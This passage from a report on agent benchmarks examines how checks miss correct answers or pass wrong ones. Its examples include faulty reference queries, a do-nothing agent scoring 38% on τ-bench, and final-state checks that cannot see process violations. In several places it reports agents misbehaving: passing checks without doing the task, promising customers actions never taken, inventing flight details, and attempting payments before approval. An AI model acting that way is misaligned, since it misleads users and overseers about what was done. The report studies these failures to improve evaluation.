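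If nothing in the graph answers a question, *T* is empty, and an agent that correctly submits nothing gets 0/0. *T2S-Metrics* (Taghzouti, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a software library with more than 20 measures for generated SPARQL, includes a version of F1 with special rules for empty sets. Other researchers leave out questions that have no answer in the graph, so their scores don't show whether a system can recognize them.

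### When the reference is an arbitrary part of the answer

*Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (Fitch, 2026) describes a case in which a better system got a lower F1. DBLP-QuAD 2.0 is a benchmark of questions about DBLP, a knowledge graph of computer science publications. For 998 of its 1,000 test questions, the reference query limits the number of rows returned, nearly always to ten. Of those queries, 723 don't specify an order, so the database can return any suitable rows.

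If 100 papers answer a question but the reference answer lists only ten of them, a query that returns all 100 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. Its F1 is 2 × 10 / (10 + 100), or about 0.18, because the other 90 papers count as errors even though they are correct.

Fitch tested a system that shows a language model a description of the graph and has it write a single query. In some runs the description used DBLP's own names for relations, and in others it used clearer names, which a program then translated back. "Match" is the share of answers that contain all the reference rows, and "Exact" is the share that contain nothing else:

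| Version of the benchmark | Names | Match | Exact | F1 by row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | DBLP's own | 43.0% | 10.7% | 23.0% |
| 2.0 | Clearer | 52.9% | 11.3% | 17.5% |
| 3.1 | DBLP's own | 74.9% | 56.0% | 62.3% |
| 3.1 | Clearer | 89.9% | 81.3% | 79.0% |

In version 2.0, the clearer names raised Match by almost ten points but lowered F1. Fitch attributes the drop to the improved system returning the full answer more often and losing marks for every valid row that wasn't among the ten in the reference answer. Version 3.1, which Fitch wrote, removes nearly all the unstable limits, and all the measures rise together.

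Fitch, who built the system under test, argues that most of the improvement between versions comes from the references. That is probably right, but version 3.1 also has repaired queries and clearer questions, and Fitch didn't test these changes separately.

Match has the opposite weakness to F1, because a query that returned every publication in DBLP would often pass. The choice between Match and Exact can change which model comes first. On version 3.1, Gemma-4-31B scored slightly higher than Qwen3.6-27B on Match (90.3% against 89.9%) but much lower on Exact (75.1% against 81.4%).

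### When two SPARQL results are equal

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the SPARQL standard, has an exact rule for comparing results. W3C's *SPARQL1.1* test documentation applies it to database programs, to see whether they run queries correctly. Two results are equal under these conditions:

- Every row in one result can be paired with a matching row in the other, with none left over. Repeated rows therefore count, as in a multiset.
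- Identifiers and values are identical.
- Entities without identifiers, called blank nodes, match if one consistent renaming makes them the same.
- Order doesn't matter unless the expected result numbers its rows.

The SPARQL keyword REDUCED is an exception because it allows, but doesn't require, a database to drop some repeated rows. If a row occurs *E(r)* times in the expected result, the database passes with any number of copies from 1 to *E(r)*.

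Checks of agents are often more lenient about repeated rows, which F1 ignores because it compares sets. But the rule about identifiers is useful for agents too.

**Identifiers and labels.** A label such as "Tintin" could refer to a character or a series of comics, while the identifier m.02115h refers to one particular comic, so it is better for checks to compare identifiers. This doesn't help if the question is ambiguous. Many authors in DBLP share a name, so Fitch added identifiers to 266 questions to show which author or other entity was meant. This makes the check fairer, but an agent no longer has to work out who or what the question is about.

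**Languages and data types.** A graph can store a city's name as "Cologne" in English and "Köln" in German. A query for the name that doesn't specify a language returns both, so if the reference contains only the English one, precision falls to 1/2. Numbers also have types. Under the W3C rule, the integer 5 and the decimal 5.0 are different values, although AgentBench's database check accepts either. Saving results as a CSV file removes the types and language tags, which keeps correct answers from failing over these differences but also makes the number 2.2 identical to the text "2.2".

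**Blank nodes.** A graph can record that somebody lived in Paris without giving that person an identifier. The database then invents a temporary name, which may be different each time. Suppose two results contain these rows:

| Expected person | Expected city | Returned person | Returned city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | Paris | x | Paris |
| b | Paris | y | Paris |
| b | Rome | x | Rome |

The results are equal, because x can stand for b and y for a. But a program working from top to bottom would first match x with a, and then find no row showing that a lived in Rome. It would have to go back and try x = b. *Re: Example PHP to check the results between 2 trees* (2014), a message on a W3C mailing list, explains this procedure, called backtracking. Its writer found only about two official tests that required it, so a simpler program would usually work.

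One thing can have several identifiers. A paper in DBLP has a DBLP identifier and may have another from OpenCitations, a database of citations. Fitch's system failed to match the reference on 101 questions in version 3.1, and 24 of these were about citations. The reference queries return OpenCitations identifiers, but the system converts them to DBLP identifiers. The conversion doesn't always work, because only 71% of DBLP's publications have an OpenCitations identifier.

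Relations can have duplicates too. DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, has two relations called "origin", dbo:origin and dbp:origin, which don't always lead to the same entities. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) classifies 43 errors that one system made on DBpedia questions, 20 of which were mismatches of this kind. The question doesn't indicate which relation to use, so some of these errors are weak evidence that the system misunderstood it. In three other cases, the system wrote a character in an identifier as a code, such as %E2%80%93 for a dash, and the database didn't match the identifier to the right entity.

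### Answers with several columns

Many SPARQL queries return more than one column. *SPARQL-LLM* combines the values from all columns into one set before computing F1. Suppose the question asks which country has the most cities, and the system returns the right country along with its number of cities. The reference has one value and the answer has two, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 2/3, although the answer is correct and arguably more helpful. Four of the 43 errors came from extra columns like this.

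Putting everything into one set can also let a wrong answer pass. If the reference pairs France with Paris and Italy with Rome, an answer that pairs France with Rome and Italy with Paris contains the same four values and gets an F1 of 1.

*GRASP* (2025), which describes the system with high recall in the TEXT2SPARQL competition, avoids both problems by matching whole rows and ignoring extra columns. This matching is slow, so the paper uses an ordinary exact F1 for results with more than 1,024 rows. An extra column that is ignored in a short answer could therefore ruin the score of a long one.

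*GRASP* also has a rule for yes-or-no questions. One LifelongAgentBench task is "is a model of opel super 6 related to a eagle talon?", but its reference actions end with a set of car models. An agent could reasonably answer this with SPARQL's ASK command, which returns true or false. Under the *GRASP* rule, such an answer gets full marks if it means the same as the reference.

As with SQL, comparing the text of queries would be far too strict. Taghzouti and colleagues found that none of the queries systems generated for one part of the 2025 TEXT2SPARQL competition was identical to its reference query. *From Graph Retrieval to Schema Realization* (2025) reports both the share of answer sets that match exactly and the average F1, a sensible choice because each measure makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

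SPARQL-LLM won the 2026 competition with fairly high F1 scores: 0.72 on English and 0.78 on Spanish questions about DBpedia, and 0.85 on English and 0.81 on German questions about the company's graph. Each score is an average over 50 questions, so one more fully correct answer can raise it by as much as 0.02.

### Frozen and live graphs

The starting state of a knowledge-graph task is a particular version of the graph. For AgentBench, Liu and colleagues run their own copy of Freebase. Google closed Freebase in 2016, so its last version will never change, and a correct answer stays correct. But the facts are old. If a question is about the current leader of a country, the agent has to name whoever held the office when the data were last updated.

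Wikidata, by contrast, changes all the time. It has more than 120 million entities, which people and programs edit, according to the paper on *WiDiff*, a tool for studying these edits (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026). Some edits record changes in the world, some correct mistakes, and others are vandalism.

Suppose a benchmark stores a list of a director's 12 films, and she then releases another. An agent that queries Wikidata returns all 13. Its exact match is 0 and its F1 is 24/25, although its answer is up to date. Re-running the reference query just before the comparison solves this, because both queries then return 13 films.

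*Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) uses the 394 test questions of QALD-10, a benchmark based on Wikidata. It scores answers separately against the published reference answers and against the results of re-running the reference queries on a live copy of Wikidata. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that many published answers are out of date.

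Re-running the reference query also has problems. If Wikidata's editors start recording films with a different relation, the old query may find nothing, and an agent that finds all 13 films by exploring the graph is then marked wrong. If a vandal deletes a film, both queries miss it and the agent passes, which is fair to the agent but doesn't make the answer true. Two researchers who test the same agent a month apart may also get different scores.

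For a graph that doesn't change, storing the reference answers is clearly better than re-running the reference query, because re-running can distort the score if the query keeps ten arbitrary rows. On DBLP-QuAD 2.0, Fitch's system got a Match of between 52.1% and 52.9% in five runs when the reference queries were re-run, but a stable 57.6% when Fitch computed the reference results once and stored them.

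Even when the graph is frozen, some reference results can change, because in 28 questions of version 3.1 the reference query also fetches data from other public databases. Scores from different copies of a graph also aren't comparable. For example, GRASP got an F1 of 0.207 on 50 questions about UniProt, a database of proteins, using a copy with 4 million entities. SPARQL-LLM got 0.414 on 126 questions, using the live database with billions of entities. *SPARQL-LLM* warns against comparing these numbers.

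Some recent benchmarks combine old and new versions of a graph. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) takes its questions from a 2015 extract of Wikidata, but runs their queries on the current version and rejects any question that relies on a fact no longer there. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) does almost the reverse. It compares two versions of Wikidata and builds questions from the facts that are new or different in the later one. For a question *q* and the later version *G_T1*, it requires a single answer *a\**:

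*Answer(q, G_T1) = a\**

A model can't easily answer such questions from memory if the facts changed after its training, but researchers who use the questions later need the same version of the graph.

### Facts missing from the graph

A triple is usually missing from the graph because nobody has entered it, not because it is false. The F-1 engines of the Saturn V rocket, which the company Rocketdyne designed, also burned kerosene and used the gas-generator cycle. None of this is in the five-triple graph, so the reference answer is Tom Mueller alone. An agent that answered "Tom Mueller and Rocketdyne" would be right but would get a precision of 1/2, an F1 of 2/3 and an exact match of 0.

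In AgentBench this can't happen in quite the same way, because agents can submit only what they find in the graph. But a missing fact can still make the reference answer wrong. If Freebase lacks one of the characters on the Tintin cover, the reference count is too low, and a person who counted them correctly would fail.

Questions about the highest or lowest value are even more fragile, because one missing value can make the whole answer wrong. Another LifelongAgentBench task asks for the short story set in a particular fictional universe that "is know to have the earliest copyright date". If the graph has no date for the earliest story, argmin returns a different one. That answer is slightly easier to defend here, because the question is literally about the earliest known date.

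Researchers test agents on incomplete knowledge graphs by deleting triples. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally defines the task as finding an answer from *𝒯′*, a subset of the complete set of triples *𝒯* that lacks some of those needed for the answer. The check compares the agent's answer with the one from *𝒯*, so an agent can get credit for a fact that isn't in its own graph. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) uses versions of two Freebase benchmarks with 40% of the triples randomly removed. *MissDiag* (2026) tests the same system with and without the missing triples to measure how much they matter.

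These tests measure how well an agent copes with gaps, but not how many correct answers an ordinary benchmark rejects, because *𝒯* itself contains only what people have entered. Real gaps also aren't random. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) points out that graphs cover some kinds of entities much better than others and often have little on obscure ones. A benchmark with many questions about obscure entities would therefore probably reject more true answers than random deletion suggests.

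A graph can also contain false facts. *SPARQL-LLM* includes a DBpedia question about which country has the highest population. The reference query returns Mudikandam, a village in India listed with 9.2 quintillion inhabitants. The system's query considers only countries and returns the Commonwealth of Nations, because the data classify it as one. A check against the reference answer would therefore pass an agent that named the village, but fail both the system's more careful query and an agent that answered "India" from general knowledge.

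## Errors in the reference answer and in the check

Every check described so far assumes that an agent did the task if and only if its result agrees with the reference answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) applies this rule to τ-bench's comparison of final databases.

The premise is that every run that matches the reference did the task, and that every run that did the task matches the reference. The DBpedia question about the country with the highest population is a counterexample to both claims, because the check passes an agent that names a village and fails one that answers "India". Such questions are too common for researchers to ignore. Klopfenstein and colleagues came across wrong reference queries in BIRD without looking for them, and a later audit found hundreds of faulty examples.

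### How often reference queries are wrong

Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two benchmarks in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. BIRD Mini-Dev contains 498 distinct questions selected from BIRD. Spider 2.0-Snow is harder, with databases that average more than 800 columns. The audit covered the 121 of its 547 questions for which its developers have published reference queries.

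In the first stage of the audit, an AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 examined every example. It ran test queries on the database, for instance to see whether a column contained what the annotator had assumed, and wrote a report on any problems. Two researchers then independently checked every example the agent had flagged, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. Finally, the team searched the same databases for other examples with the same mistakes. For BIRD, they also added errors that the company Arcwise had found in an earlier review.

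Jin and Zhu sorted the errors into four kinds. One example can contain several:

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | The question gives a latitude and a longitude, but the query swaps them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the database | An event's budget is spread over several rows, but the query doesn't add them up | 152 | 44 |
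| The background knowledge is wrong | The annotator took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, but it includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | The "doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

The swapped coordinates come from a question about the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake takes the longitude first, but the reference query gives the latitude first, so it looks up the weather in northwestern Ukraine. An agent that queried the right place would almost certainly fail the check.

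The percentages count faulty examples, which don't always lead to wrong verdicts. An agent may read an ambiguous question the same way as the annotator, and a faulty query can still return the right rows. But people probably missed some errors, because they didn't systematically review the examples in which the AI agent had found nothing wrong.

The figure for Spider 2.0-Snow is also out of date. Jin and Zhu audited the reference queries as they stood on 20 August 2025, and the benchmark's developers updated them on 29 October. The audited version had already gone through two rounds of validation, in which the developers corrected 45% of the examples and then another 5%.

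### Leaderboards before and after correction

To find out how much the errors affect scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the background knowledge in 17. In six cases they also changed the database so that a wrong query would no longer match by coincidence. They then ran 16 open-source agents from BIRD's leaderboard on both versions.

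Twelve agents improved and four got worse, with changes ranging from −7% to 31% of the original score. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. Some agents moved by as many as nine places:

| Agent | Rank on the original questions | Rank on the corrected questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual-SQL | 1st | 7th |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2nd | 11th |
| GSR | 4th | 13th |
| GenaSQL | 6th | 1st (tied) |
| CHESS | 7th | 1st (tied) |
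| MAC-SQL | 14th | 5th |

CHESS's original query was often correct. In 12 of the cases where its result changed from fail to pass, Jin and Zhu had corrected only the reference query. In 11 of these, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotator had left out a DISTINCT, so the reference query counted some items more than once.

SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56% to 52%, made the same DISTINCT mistake as the annotators in two questions, and the original check marked those answers correct. An agent trained on BIRD's examples could easily learn to repeat such mistakes. This may have helped Contextual-SQL reach first place, because it selects its answers with a model trained on BIRD's training set.

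Jin and Zhu compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected questions was only 0.32. With 16 agents, a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.23).

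The exact ranks don't mean much, since each question is worth one percentage point and a few questions can separate agents by several places. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose slightly. The corrected questions were also clearer, so some of the new passes come from better instructions rather than better checking. Still, the corrections changed almost a quarter of all verdicts, turning an average of 16.4 fails per agent into passes and 8.0 passes into fails.

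Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed all τ-bench tasks by hand and found similar errors. In one task, the reference answer exchanges an item for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid. In another, it gives a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's rules allow this only after the passenger has changed or cancelled the booking. The instructions also lacked important details, such as which of two credit cards to use, in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these problems limited agents' scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

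They corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, averaging over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks. Here too, the simulated customers' fuller instructions probably explain part of the improvement.

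### Outcome validity and task validity

A score can mislead even if every reference answer is right. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions that a benchmark should meet:

- **Outcome validity:** the check passes a run exactly when the agent did the task.
- **Task validity:** an agent can do the task exactly when it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

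The swapped coordinates are a failure of outcome validity, because an agent can answer the question correctly and be marked wrong. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop programs, has a problem with task validity. Some of its tasks depend on live websites, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke when those websites changed, so even an agent that browses very well would fail them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this understates one agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

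They assessed ten popular benchmarks in this way and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks.

In these tasks, the customer asks for something that the company's rules forbid, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses, so the correct final database is identical to the starting one. The check also requires no particular words in the agent's messages, so both parts of τ-bench's score are already 1 before the agent does anything.

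Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, since the agent passes without knowing anything about airline tickets. It could equally count as a failure of outcome validity. If the task includes telling the customer that a refund isn't possible, the idle agent hasn't completed it, and the check should have failed the run.

On Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, 13 of the 26 results are below the idle agent's 38%, and the best is 56%. The accompanying paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), confirms that the evaluation used the 50 public airline tasks.

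These 13 agents may still have been useful. The idle agent passes the 19 of the 50 tasks that require no change and fails the other 31, while a real agent may pass some of the 31 but make forbidden changes in some of the 19. The overall score doesn't show which tasks an agent passed. An agent with 56% passed 28 tasks, which could be all 19 that require no change and 9 of the others, or 10 of the 19 and 18 of the others. The second agent would complete twice as many of the tasks that require a change, but it would break the rules in nine tasks.

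The benchmark's maintainers and users have since fixed many of the tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems with their grading or instructions. A second *Benchmark* page describes a version with only the other 26. In March 2026 Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released τ³-bench with corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Sierra says the update corrects wrong expected actions, resolves ambiguities and tightens the evaluation criteria. The company credits Amazon's audit for many of the changes. The maintainers now mark Yao and colleagues' original code as outdated.

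Correcting individual tasks doesn't change why an idle agent can pass, though. Success on the airline and shop tasks in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, still depends on the final database and on whether the agent communicated the required information (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026; *Divergent Paths*, 2026). An agent that did nothing would still pass any task that requires no change and no particular message. Cuadron and colleagues even created such a task when they removed the undeserved $150 certificate from their reference answer, because the correct agent then leaves the database unchanged.

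### How errors shift a score

Suppose an agent really does the task in a share *s* of its runs. The false-fail rate is the share of these successful runs that the check rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of unsuccessful runs that it accepts. The score that researchers see is then:

*observed pass rate = s × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − s) × false-pass rate*

For example, let *s* be 60%, the false-fail rate 10% and the false-pass rate 5%. Out of 100 runs, the agent does the task in 60, and the check passes 54 of them. It doesn't do the task in the other 40, and the check passes 2 of them. The observed pass rate is 56%.

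If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate:

*s = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)*

Here this gives (0.56 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.60.

If these error rates were the same for every agent, the check would make the differences between agents smaller but keep their order. A true gap of 10 points would become 8.5. But a check's error rates can vary between agents, as they did for CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B, and then a worse agent can come out ahead:

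| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the agent did the task | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| False fails | 6 (10% of 60) | 2 (4% of 50) |
| False passes | 2 (5% of 40) | 10 (20% of 50) |
| Observed pass rate | 56% | 58% |

Agent B might tend to make the same mistakes as the annotators. Its wrong answers would then often match wrong references, while Agent A would lose points for correct answers that differ from them.

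Errors can also cancel out. If the false-pass rate for Agent A were 15%, the check would pass 54 + 6 = 60 runs. The score would be exactly right even though 12 of the 100 verdicts were wrong.

To estimate the true rate, people can review random samples of both the passes and the fails. For Agent A, they would find that it did the task in about 96% of the passes and 14% of the fails. Weighting these by the observed pass and fail rates gives 0.56 × 0.96 + 0.44 × 0.14, or about 0.60 again. Reviewing only the passes would reveal none of the false fails.

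### Wrong verdicts in training

When developers train a model on the results of a check, wrong verdicts can teach it mistakes. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another:

*advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose the reference query for a question contains a mistake, and a model answers the question four times. Three answers are correct, and the fourth makes the same mistake as the reference. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The wrong answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each correct one gets about −0.58, so training pushes the model towards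 the annotator's mistake.

If none of the four answers had matched the faulty reference, all the rewards would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. A wrong reference therefore does the most harm when it contains a mistake the model already tends to make.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) measures the effect of these errors. SQL experts reviewed about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set and corrected errors in 61% of them. Zhu and Choi then trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, and tested it on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, one with only the reference queries corrected and the other with the questions and background knowledge corrected as well.

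Training on the verified examples raised the model's accuracy by 7.2 points on the version with corrected queries only and by 5.0 points on the fully corrected one. Training on BIRD's original examples lowered it by 7.0 and 5.0 points respectively, although there were 3.8 times as many. In a separate test, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in 5 of the 30 questions that needed it.

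The benefit also appeared with another model and another benchmark. Zhu and Choi trained Qwen3-235B on each set of examples and tested it on two versions of Spider 2.0. The model trained on verified examples scored 11.8 points higher on one version and 14.0 points higher on the other.

Even with a correct reference, a wrong query can pass by coincidence. In one case, the model had to average a customer's order totals but averaged the prices of individual items. The query passed because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. During a trial run, Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL to search for databases on which rewarded queries and their references return different results. It found one for 32.8% of the rewards on average, and this share didn't fall as the model improved. Some of these databases may be unrealistic, so the share of rewarded queries that would mislead a user is probably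 lower.

Zhu and Choi responded by reducing the reward from 1 to 0.8 whenever VeriEQL found a difference. They kept most of the reward because VeriEQL isn't fully reliable either. They also lowered the reward if the model didn't explain how its query used the background knowledge. Together, these changes added another 2.8 and 3.8 points. The model trained on BIRD's original examples got worse even with the same adjusted rewards, so better rewards didn't make up for bad references.

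The final model scored 93.8% on the fully corrected version and 93.0% on the other, using the most common result from 16 attempts for the latter. Zhu and Choi call this human-level because people scored 92.96% on BIRD. But those people answered questions from BIRD's original test set, where some reference answers are probably wrong too, so they might well have scored higher on corrected questions.

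Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task, even when its reference answers are right.

### Finding and correcting errors

The simplest way to test a check is to run the reference solution through it, as Liu and colleagues did for AgentBench's generated tasks. But this can't show that the reference is right, because a wrong reference query always matches its own result.

Even a careful description of how developers verified their answers is weak evidence that the answers are correct. On their checklist, Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for verified reference answers and solvable tasks because Yao and colleagues had described their manual checks and provided reference solutions. Cuadron and colleagues later found the errors by going through the tasks.

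A do-nothing baseline is also easy to run, and it should score 0 on tasks that require a change. Developers should at least report results for tasks that require no change separately. For a question, the equivalent baseline is an empty answer. Zhu and Choi rewrote training questions whose correct result was empty so that a model couldn't earn a reward by returning nothing. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, came with results for a trivial system.

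Unusual scores can also point to errors. When agents consistently passed one type of task in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, Zhu and colleagues investigated and found a flaw in the set-up. Fixing it lowered the agents' success rates by 10 percentage points. A task that every agent fails is also worth investigating.

None of these tests would catch the K-12 mistake. Somebody has to read the question, look at the data and know what K-12 means. An AI reviewer can do some of this work. On BIRD Mini-Dev, it cost $0.44 per example, and 83% of the examples it flagged had errors. But on BIRD's training set, it found only 24.5% of the errors that the experts corrected.

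Zhu and Choi had an expert examine each example before reading the AI reviewer's report, so that the report wouldn't limit what the expert looked for. A second expert independently checked each proposed correction and rejected 16.2% of those from the first round. Some examples needed four rounds. For some questions, the experts also changed how the check compared results. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, for instance, the revised check accepts any two from the full list.

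Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark makes its scores less precise. With τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a single run, but with Princeton's 26 tasks it rises to almost 10. Scores from different versions of a benchmark also aren't comparable. GPT-5 got 45.3% on one of these two sets and 78.9% on the other, so anyone who reports a τ-bench score should name the version.

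## What the final state does not show

In one of LifelongAgentBench's operating-system tasks, the agent must create /tmp/file1, /tmp/file2 and /tmp/file3, set each file's permissions to 600, and use the `sleep` command to pause for one second after creating each file. A check script can easily confirm that the files exist and that only their owner can read or change them. The pauses are much harder to confirm because they affect only the times that Linux records for the files.

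If those times are less than a second apart, the agent probably didn't pause. A longer gap is weak evidence of a pause, because an agent that creates each file in a separate turn may well need more than a second to write its next command. The `touch` command can also set a file's time to any value. If the agent set the last file's permissions before its final pause, that pause leaves no trace in the files.

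Zheng and colleagues count `sleep` as one of the 29 operating-system skills that their benchmark's tasks exercise, but an agent that passes without using it hasn't shown that skill.

A cleverer script wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose two runs, *τ₁* and *τ₂*, take different actions but end in exactly the same state. A check *V* that receives only the final state *E_f* must give both the same verdict:

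*if E_f(τ₁) = E_f(τ₂), then V(E_f(τ₁)) = V(E_f(τ₂))*

If one run was acceptable and the other wasn't, the check is wrong about one of them.

It helps to check separately whether the agent reached the goal, whether it followed the rules, and whether it harmed anything else. The final state usually shows whether the agent reached the goal. It also shows damage that remains when the agent stops, at least in the tables or files that the check compares. It often can't show whether the agent followed the rules along the way.

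An agent that has to update a customer's address might delete the whole record by mistake and then insert it again with the new address. If every value is right, a check of the final state finds nothing wrong, even if it compares whole tables to catch unwanted changes to other rows. But a delivery program that looked up the customer between the deletion and the insertion would have found no record.

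An agent that opens a salary file while looking for something else leaves the file's contents unchanged. Linux can record when a program last read a file, but by default it doesn't update this time at every read, and the time doesn't show where the contents went.

An agent can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. If a customer wants a refund for a lamp and the agent takes the price from someone else's order for the same lamp, the refund will be correct unless the two customers paid different prices.

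### Goal, process and protection

Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, check for all three. Their benchmark has 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agent talks to a simulated customer, finds the rules that apply among 789 documents, some of them outdated, and can use 601 business tools. A run succeeds only if it meets three sets of conditions:

*success = G ∧ P ∧ F*

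The symbol ∧ means "and". *G* is true if the agent achieved what the customer asked for, *P* if it met the requirements for how to do it, and *F* if it left protected objects alone and caused no prohibited side effects. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment therefore fails even if the money later comes back.

In one task, the customer must pay an accountant a $60 retainer immediately and another $40 within two minutes, while always keeping at least $20 in the account. In one run, the balance changed like this:

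| Event | Balance |
| --- | --- |
| Start | $60.00 |
| The agent pays the retainer of $60 | $0.00 |
| A refund of $18.66 arrives | $18.66 |
| The agent posts an interest correction of $50 | $68.66 |
| The agent pays the remaining $40 | $28.66 |

The accountant received both payments and the final balance was above $20, so a check of the final state would pass the run. Zhao and colleagues fail it because the balance fell to zero during the run.

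Another run's failure is more debatable. The agent tried to make a payment before the customer had approved it, and the payment tool rejected the attempt. The agent then obtained approval and completed the task, but the run still failed on *P*. This is strict, since the customer lost nothing, but only the tool prevented an unauthorized payment, and another company's tool might not have done so.

The results show how much the extra conditions change the scores:

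| Model | Goal only | All three | Runs that broke a process or protection condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 43.3% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.3% | 39.3% | 24.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 6.0% |

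Counting broken conditions as failures lowers most models' scores by less than five points. Qwen3.8-27B loses more than nine and falls from fifth place to seventh. In 14 of its 150 runs it reached the goal but broke a condition, and in eight of those the violation was a rejected attempt to act before approval. If those attempts were not counted as violations, its score could rise to 38.0%, level with Muse Spark. The small gap at the top of the table means little, because Claude Opus 5 attempted each task only once.

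The last column shows that GLM-5.3-Flash broke a process or protection condition in 44 of its 150 runs. It had reached the goal in only 7 of those 44. The other 37 count as failures under both kinds of scoring, the same as a run in which the agent did nothing. For a company, an agent that fails and also makes an unauthorized payment is considerably worse than one that only fails.

### Rules about what agents tell customers

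τ-bench's check compares databases and looks for required information in the agent's messages, but an agent can also tell a customer something false. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed runs that had passed this check. They kept a pass only if the agent also met six conditions: it followed the company's rules, described them correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

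Between 27% and 78% of the passes broke at least one condition, depending on the model and the type of task. Excluding those passes lowered GPT-5's pass rate on the shop tasks from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral behind Kimi. Mistral's violations included invented flight details and wrong refund calculations. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, got the customer's confirmation and then never carried it out.

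These figures depend on the judgement of a language model, GPT-5, which read the conversations, including its own, and decided whether each condition held. People then reviewed all 131 passes on the airline tasks in which GPT-5 had found a violation, and confirmed about 94% of them. This is good evidence that most of the reported violations are real, but it doesn't show how many GPT-5 missed.

The choice of rules also has a large effect. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of how agents break instructions, found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench.

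*Willful Disobedience* counts 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, but 449 of them were of a single rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Breaking this rule rarely harms the customer. A figure for "runs with at least one violation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agents broke.

This may partly explain why the differences in BizAgentBench are so much smaller, since its conditions mostly concern approvals, balances and protected records, not the wording of messages. However, the models and tasks also differ.

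### Damage and attempted damage

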